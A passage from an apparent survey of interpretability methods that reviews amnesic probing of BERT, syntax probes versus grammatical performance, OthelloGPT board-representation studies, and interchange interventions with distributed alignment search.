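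1. Record BERT's final vectors for words with known labels, such as parts of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the labels.
3. Project out each direction w that the probe uses, by replacing every vector h with h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1.
4. Train a new probe on the resulting vectors and project out its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
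5. Pass the final vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

Steps 2 to 4 are known as iterative nullspace projection. The repetition matters because a model may store the same information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, projecting out that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number just as well.

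The table gives Elazar and colleagues' results for six properties. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as "subject of". Before any property was removed, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time because that word was in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
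| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not track importance, with a rank correlation of only 0.085 between the two. But six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the procedure removed more directions for some properties than for others. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, because probes could find them with over 80% accuracy, yet removing them did not harm word prediction. Removing them did cause a small drop when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Accuracy then fell from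 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends, slightly lower than after random removal.

The random directions in the last column are the first of two controls. Any large change to the vectors might harm BERT, so Elazar and colleagues counted a property as used only if removing it did more damage than removing the same number of random directions. For the second control, they added the correct label back to each vector as extra numbers and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% with the 12 tags but only to 73.8% with dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels must have destroyed other information as well. Even full recovery would show only that the label can make up for the loss, which may still include other information.

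BERT's errors also support the claim that it uses part of speech. With the target word hidden, removing the 12 tags cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Grammar narrows the choice of word much more for determiners than for nouns, so the larger drop for determiners is roughly what we would expect if BERT had lost part-of-speech information.

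The main weakness is again confounds. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role, so removing the role may also remove the position. The number of directions removed is also a problem, because BERT's vectors have 768 entries and removing 738 directions, even overlapping ones, leaves little intact.

This second problem proved serious when *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three of the properties. For the 45 tags, removing the probe's directions cut accuracy to 14.6%, but removing random directions cut it further, to 4.9%. Removing random directions also reduced accuracy more for dependency labels. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, these results are no evidence that BERT uses either property.

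Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average of all the others. LEACE removes about as many directions and provably leaves no linear information about the labels. For the 45 tags, accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it near 94%. For the 12 tags, it fell only to 86.9% and 90.2%. So BERT's predictions seem to depend on the information in these directions, but much less than the original figures suggested. Both methods can still remove correlated information, since the average noun differs from the average verb in more than part of speech.

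### Syntax probes and grammatical performance in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores make fewer grammatical mistakes, as one might expect if probes revealed the grammar that models rely on. The study covered 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Agarwal and colleagues used probes to recover parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "the boy greets the guy", both "boy" and "guy" link to "greets", so they are two steps apart. One probe learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(h_i − h_j) matches the number of steps between words i and j, where h_i is the model's internal vector for word i. The probe's score is the share of correct links in the tree that these distances imply. To measure grammatical performance, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence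 pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

Models that scored ten points higher on the probe scored, on average, only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117) and explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores. Two other syntax probes predicted BLiMP scores no better. Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. But a control probe, which Agarwal and colleagues had trained on similarity between words rather than syntax, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, so one isolated correlation is weak evidence that syntax probes predict grammatical performance.

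Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences in four difficult test sets to see whether the probe found the link that mattered most, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time. This rate depends on how hard each task is, so a rate near 50% doesn't necessarily mean that they agree only by chance. For example, a probe that always found the link would agree with the model only half the time if the model got half the pairs right.

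Agarwal and colleagues found a positive but uncertain slope between probing scores and grammatical performance across 32 models. That result can't establish their conclusion that linear probing does not predict grammatical performance at all. It does show that a good parse-tree score is weak evidence that a model will have good grammar. Because they did not intervene on any model, their results leave open whether the models use the parse trees. All 32 might use them and differ in grammatical skill for other reasons.

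### Brackets and shapes

Artificial tasks make it easier to say which variables a network needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network must track which of the open brackets was opened last. It doesn't need the depth (the number of brackets currently open) or the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

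Probes identified the last open bracket perfectly but recovered depth and distance less well, with correlations between predicted and true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the network's attention from a closing position to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. Removing the depth direction from the network's state had no effect on the harder variants. Removing the two main directions for distance also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

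Sharma and colleagues summarize this by saying that the network causally uses only the last open bracket. However, they tested that signal by blocking a connection and the other two by removing directions, so the difference could come from the method. When they removed the direction for the last open bracket from the network's state, the effect was much smaller than when they blocked the connection.

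Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to set how much weight each token gets. The share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, so the network does seem to depend on these directions when it finds the bracket. Removing the directions from the network's state may have changed so little because the probes read the final layer, after attention has found the bracket.

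Timing also matters in the network that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer on synthetic images with one to ten shapes until it made no mistakes, then compared probes with patching at each layer.

| Vector | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
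| Patch with a shape | Last | Yes | No |
| Summary of the image | Middle | Yes | No |
| Summary of the image | Last | Yes | Yes |

Probes could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the vector from one image to another changed the answer only when it was done in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the patches into the summary vector in the middle layers, which would override the copied value. They did not test this explanation directly, and all their results come from 20 pairs of images and one trained network. Still, the table shows that a probe's accuracy at a layer can be a bad guide to whether intervening there will change the answer.

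### When removal changes nothing

Researchers often remove only the direction that a probe found and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the network doesn't use the property. Jiang tested this reasoning on small networks of five designs. The tasks included parity, which means reporting whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd, and keeping track of a series of reorderings of three objects.

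On these two tasks, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. But a new probe that Jiang trained after the removal recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the information was still present. On parity in one network, the first probe scored 98.7% and the new one 98.8%. When Jiang kept removing directions, up to a limit of 100, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 4%. The original null results were therefore badly misleading, and training one more probe would have shown this.

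Later layers may rebuild a property after it has been removed from one layer so that no linear probe can find it there. Elazar and colleagues removed linearly accessible information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, and probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If such a removal has no effect on the model's behavior, that shows only that the network can do without linearly accessible part of speech at that layer, not that it doesn't use part of speech.

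One of Jiang's networks had only one task, which was to report parity. After the removal of 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely above guessing, but the network's accuracy did not fall. Either parity survived in a form that linear probes can't read, or the network computed it again afterwards.

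## The board position inside a model trained on Othello moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for the whole position in the board game Othello inside a network trained only on lists of moves. The position is a much larger variable than parity or the last open bracket.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so knowing which player placed each disc is not enough to know the current position.

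The network, OthelloGPT, is an eight-layer transformer with 512 numbers in each activation vector. It reads a game as a list of the squares played and predicts the next one. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The top prediction of the copy trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained a third copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

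However, legal predictions are weak evidence that a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Random moves are legal less often in Othello, but Li and colleagues still needed to look inside the network to test whether it tracked the board.

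### Reading and editing the board

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

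Like a control task, the untrained network helps to check whether the probe is computing the board by itself. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe could not decode the board accurately from it. The probe's accuracy on the trained network therefore depends on what that network learned.

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They ran the network on a partial game and changed a middle layer's activation vector x by repeated small steps:

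x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from a target board, which differs from the real board in one square, and α sets the step size. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers also read unedited information from earlier in the game. For a target board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

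After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Without it, the average was 2.68, because the network's predictions still fitted the real board. The edit worked even better on 1,000 boards that legal play can never reach, where it cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game contains such a board, so the network can't have memorized which moves are legal on it.

Because the predictions changed to match the edited board, this experiment gives better evidence that a model uses a representation than Lakretz and colleagues got by setting their number units to zero.

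### Probing for the wrong variable

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Their probes supported only the narrower claim that a linear probe can't recover *black* and *white*. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% with the old labels to 99.6% with the new ones.

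Nanda found these labels by studying single units. His account of the work, *Actually Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world*, describes a unit that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black usually plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the unit was responding to an opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's own disc on E2.

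Simple algebra shows why the linear probe failed. For an occupied square, let m = 1 if the disc is mine and 0 if it is theirs, and let w = 1 if white is about to move and 0 if black is. The disc is black when exactly one of m and w is 1. A linear probe gives each case a score am + bw + c. The scores of the two black cases, (m, w) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores of the two white cases, (1, 1) and (0, 0). So no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other.

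A nonlinear probe can get the answer with two hidden units. If ReLU(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, then

black = ReLU(m − w) + ReLU(w − m).

Nanda suspected that the original probe had learned something like this. In another test that supported the idea, he trained a linear probe on only one player's turns. The probe was nearly perfect on those turns, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns when he reversed its output.

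The original probe therefore tested for a different variable from the one the network kept. The probe could compute "black" from "mine" and whose turn it was. Li and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network could not have revealed this, because an untrained network doesn't provide that information.

Their edits could not have revealed it either. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from mine to theirs or the reverse, so a successful edit fits both descriptions. To tell them apart, a researcher has to use the same direction on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a "mine" or "theirs" vector to the activations at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. If the network had stored black and white, a fixed "mine" direction would have pushed discs towards the wrong colour on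 half the turns. They also erased discs by adding an "empty" vector, which left 0.02 errors.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

The choice of labels also affects how well we can rule out a confound. A disc's present colour can be predicted well from who placed it, so a network could appear to track the board while ignoring every flip. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this shortcut by predicting each square from who had played there and how long ago, without computing any flips. With black/white labels, these predictions were right for 80% of squares. A linear probe on OthelloGPT was right for only 74%, so that probe gave no evidence that the network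 tracks flips.

With mine/theirs labels, the shortcut was right for 81% of squares and the linear probe for 99%. Even if all the probe's errors fell on squares that the shortcut got wrong, the probe would be right on about 92% of them. This is good evidence that OthelloGPT has a board variable, and not just a record of where each player has moved.

### Many local rules

The edits show that changing the board variable changes the predicted moves, but the network may have other ways of choosing moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the activations, when converted directly into predictions, gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. The result was similar when the probes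 had to get right only the squares that make each legal move possible.

Late in the game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may often be enough. But editing the board after move 30 still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. So the network seems to use the board throughout the game, but not to rely on it exclusively. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves, which leaves out the cases where it predicts the moves first.

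Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, questioned whether either step is a single algorithm. They found evidence that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a few squares. One rule is roughly that if a player moves to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be that player's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is the other player's, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

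They found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. For 75.2% of them, a unit in layers 4 to 6 signalled, with almost no errors, a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Other units mostly responded to the move number, which is also a useful rough guide to which moves are legal, because a corner can't be a legal move at the start of a game and is much more likely to be one near the end.

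Removing the pattern units in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of only 1.5% and had almost no effect on other squares. OthelloGPT's training included dropout, which encourages redundancy, so removing one unit at a time may understate how much the network relies on these rules.

Lin and colleagues objected to the idea that the network computes the board, and then the moves, with one short algorithm, though they said they couldn't rule out such an algorithm existing alongside the rules. They did not deny that the network has a board variable. Readers of their post questioned how much the distinction between one algorithm and many rules matters. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also makes a long series of local checks when it runs. If a transformer did these checks in parallel, they would look like a collection of unrelated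 rules.

Another reader pointed out that the obvious algorithm, replaying the game move by move, can take up to 60 steps, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers. The network also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only in the late layers, too late to use in computing the current one. A collection of partial rules may be close to the best this design can do.

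This reply would convince me if one short description generated all the rules, such as a single rule repeated for every square and direction. The rule about A4 looks messier than that. But messy rules can still produce an accurate board, so this objection is much stronger against the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello than against the claim that it uses a board variable.

### From a board variable to a world model

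Li and colleagues describe a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. In Othello, that process includes the board and the rules for which moves are legal and how each move changes the board, so a world model is more than a variable for the board position.

Vafa and colleagues tested this through the networks' behaviour. If two openings lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both. They sampled continuations that a network gave a reasonable probability after one opening, and checked whether every move in them also had at least a 1% probability after the other. The copy of OthelloGPT trained on random games passed for 98% of boards, and the copy trained on championship games for 0%. When they replaced 10% of the networks' moves with random legal ones, the copy trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally,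 compared with 5% for the copy trained on championship games.

The 1% threshold is too strict for a network trained to predict good moves, since a legal but bad move might fall just above it after one opening and just below it after another. The replacement test doesn't have this problem, so the championship copy still seems to lack a reliable model of the game. Li and colleagues' best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong on that copy, or about six per board. This counts against the reading in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which takes these results to mean that board decoding can be near-perfect in a network that is probably memorizing statistics. The championship copy was also trained on less than 1% as many games, so its poor results could come from too little data rather than the kind of games.

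Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They asked whether training on Othello helps a network with new tasks about the board. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on small sets of labelled games, and examined the networks' answers on other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer whenever two games reach the same board, and often give different answers when the boards differ. They scored both tendencies on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

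A transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained transformer scored 0.624 for distinguishing different boards, and the untrained one scored 0.843. In four other kinds of network, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they trained one network further to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to predict which moves are legal.

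One possible reply is that this test measures what a network learns next rather than what it already contains. In OthelloGPT, the nonlinear probe's error in reading the board rises from 1.7% at the second-to-last layer to 4.6% at the last. A new task that builds on the last layer might therefore make poor use of a board that exists earlier in the network. Even so, a board variable that helps so little with new questions about the board is a limited kind of world model.

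Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. The similarity makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network, but the features could still be useful only for predicting legal moves.

There is some evidence that OthelloGPT also represents how the board changes. Nanda and colleagues found directions for whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Subtracting one of these directions made the predictions fit a board without that flip fairly well, with 0.486 errors, down from 1.686. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones, such as playing on an occupied square. They did not test whether changing the activations along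 such directions would change the network's moves, so their result shows only that rule violations can be decoded.

Whether OthelloGPT has a world model therefore depends on how much the term requires. The copy trained on random games has an internal board that affects its moves in the right way, even for impossible positions, which is all that some researchers mean by the term. The evidence does not support a general model of Othello that the network can apply to new tasks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further than the experiments when it describes a "hidden internal model of the game rules and board state", since the evidence for the board is much better than the evidence for the rules. The title of a forum post about the original experiment, *Large language models learn to represent the world*, goes further still, since OthelloGPT has 25 million parameters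 and was trained only on Othello moves.

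## Swapping a hypothesised variable between runs to test an algorithm

The researchers who edited OthelloGPT's board could use the rules of Othello to work out which moves each edited board should allow. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which intermediate variables a network computes. A researcher can still guess an algorithm and test it by causal abstraction, which means checking whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

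### One swap in an addition network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imaginary network that receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. The hypothesis is that the network does the same:

S = x + y

w = z

output = S + w

The hypothesis must also specify a location for each variable, say L1 for S and L2 for w. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under interventions without that agreement showing where each variable is in the network.

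To test S, the researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). On the base input, S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input, S is 9. Inserting the source's S into the algorithm's run on the base input changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by activation patching, copying the activations at L1 from the source run into the base run. Using patching to test an algorithm's prediction is called an interchange intervention. If the network outputs 12, it matches the algorithm on this pair.

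One agreement is weak evidence. Each source digit here is 3 higher than the matching base digit, so copying any two of the three digits raises the total by 6. L1 could hold y + z or x + z, and the output would still be 12. A source of (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L1 holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
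| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the algorithm on every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs. The match must also hold for w and L2.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs on which they match:

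interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs where the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap) / (pairs tested)

A probe's score, by contrast, does not depend on whether later layers use the information in L1. If L1 held a copy of S that no later layer used, a probe could score 100%, but swapping L1 would leave the output at 6.

Ablation also involves the later layers, but it gives a much less specific prediction. Suppose that setting L1 to zero lowers the output on (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 3. The network clearly relied on L1, but L1 could have held either x + y or z, since both equal 3. If the hypothesis is right, a swap must produce a particular new answer for each pair of inputs. Lakretz and colleagues' number units still need to be tested this way.

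Swap accuracy is easy to misread when a task has few possible answers. If the answer is yes or no, about half the swaps may agree with the algorithm by chance. The sum of three digits can take 28 values, so a network will seldom produce the right one by chance. In the toy network with dogs and outdoor photographs, the wrong variable had a swap accuracy of 90%. Researchers therefore need to compare swap accuracy with a baseline and with the result for at least one rival algorithm.

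Networks can also fail the test. Geiger and colleagues trained two models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT was right 88.5% of the time, and an LSTM 46.3%. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm for the task. The LSTM showed no such match, which is unsurprising because it had not learned the task.

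### Searching for a variable spread over many units

Early swap experiments copied whole units or groups of units. This can miss a variable that the network spreads across units it also uses for other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. Rounded to two decimals, its hidden units are

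h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" when h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. Only p = q = 1 gets there, with a sum of 1.88.

Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = q = 1 as the source. Inserting the source's p into the algorithm gives "true". If we guess that h1 holds p, we copy h1 = 0.60 from the source and keep h2 = 0.94 from the base. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false" and the hypothesis fails. But the network does keep p and q apart, only along axes that are turned by 20 degrees:

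0.94h1 + 0.34h2 = p

−0.34h1 + 0.94h2 = q

If we swap the first of these combinations and leave the second alone, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

Distributed alignment search finds such axes automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number k of dimensions for the variable.
2. Start with a random rotation R, a matrix that re-expresses an activation vector h along new axes as Rh. Assign the first k entries of Rh to the variable.
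3. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace the first k entries of the base's rotated vector with the source's, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement, keeping the network's own weights fixed. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs that played no part in training R.

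When k is 1, the search amounts to finding a single direction v of length 1, and the swap in step 3 is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on small networks that receive two pairs of objects and report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first checks each pair separately reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, while the best match without rotation reached only 73%. An algorithm that just stores the first object stayed near the chance level of 50%. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation, but the gap between the two algorithms is too large for that to explain.

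In their other experiment, a BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm has a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second, and swapping this variable in layer 9 again gave 100% accuracy. The researchers then trained another rotation inside the subspace they had found, and could swap the identity of just one word with 97–98% accuracy. A yes-or-no variable doesn't contain separate words to swap, so the subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. The same test on the network that compares pairs reached only about 51% accuracy, so that network had reduced the objects to "same" or "different".

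They also ran the search on networks with random weights. It did no better than chance on small ones, which they took as a sign that the search can't construct new behaviour out of random structure. But accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so this evidence doesn't extend to very wide networks.

### Checking a price range in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of the search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. Their version also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's cost was within a given range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

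The researchers wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The first checks whether the price is above the lower bound and leaves the upper bound to the final step. The second checks the two bounds separately. The third finds the midpoint of the range and compares the price's distance from it with half the range's width. The fourth passes the two bounds together to the final step, which does all the comparing.

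Swaps can distinguish these algorithms because swapping their different variables can give different answers. Suppose the base input is 1.00 dollar with a range of 2.00 to 6.00, and the source input is 5.00 dollars with a range of 3.00 to 8.00. Inserting the source's "above the lower bound" into the base run gives "yes", because 1.00 is below the base's upper bound of 6.00. Inserting the source's range gives "no", because 1.00 is not between 3.00 and 8.00. Inserting the source's midpoint, 5.50, also gives "no".

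| Variable swapped | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound? | 90% | About 50% |
| Above the lower bound? Below the upper bound? | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| Both bounds together | 72% | About 60% |

Each figure in the middle column is the highest from seven layers, many positions in the text and three training runs, so it should beat a typical random rotation even if there is nothing to find. But at a single location, in layer 10 just after the price, the algorithm with two checks still scored 83% with the learned rotation, compared with 53% with a random one.

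The transfer tests are better evidence. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the lower-bound check using only the range 5.49 to 8.49, where its accuracy was 94%. The same rotation scored 95% on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The rotation for both checks scored 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and the same when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The researchers also trained rotations on a copy of the underlying model with random weights. The best accuracy there was 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% on every transfer test.

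This is strong evidence that Alpaca's answer depends on something like a comparison with each bound. The paper's introduction goes further, saying that Alpaca achieves "near-perfect task performance" because it implements a simple algorithm, but 85% is not near-perfect. The size of the subspaces is also a reason for caution, since each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or at least 200, while a yes-or-no variable needs only one. The extra dimensions could hold finer information, such as how far the price is from the bound, just as BERT's apparent entailment variable contained two words.

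### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can have the predicted effect without touching the variable that the network uses. Their example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The unit h1 varies with x, but the output ignores it. The unit h2 could change the output but is always 0. Only h3 carries the signal. Now swap parts of the hidden layer from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1:

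| Swap | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2, as whole units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the direction. Adding that difference to (1, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0·3 + 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if x had changed, though h3 is still 1. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from h1 and uses it to change h2, a unit that no ordinary input activates. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has a swap accuracy of 100%.

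To look for such directions in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. GPT-2 should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying this signal in a block of 3,072 units in layer 8, which the earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They also searched for one in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

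The researchers swapped each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, and measured how far GPT-2's preference for the right name shrank. A 100% reduction means the preference disappears on average, and a larger one means GPT-2 favours the wrong name. They then repeated the swap after removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this part using the three attention heads that matter most for the task.

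| Swap | Loss of preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole layer 8 block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the block, the direction's effect depends mainly on a part that does not itself affect the output, and swapping the entire block slightly strengthens the right answer. The three-unit network has a similar pattern, since swapping all of h1 and h2 has no effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. The direction there also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those attention heads are most sensitive, which is good evidence that later layers use it.

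Such directions are probably common. The block's 3,072 units pass only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output. Many of these dimensions will vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The test sentences had different names, places and wording from the training sentences, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result.

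### The reply to the dormant-pathway objection

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop the search, object to the word "illusion". Ordinary inputs move a network's activations partly along directions that later layers ignore, and they see no reason why a genuine variable should avoid those directions. They think the swaps reveal facts about how networks spread information across units.

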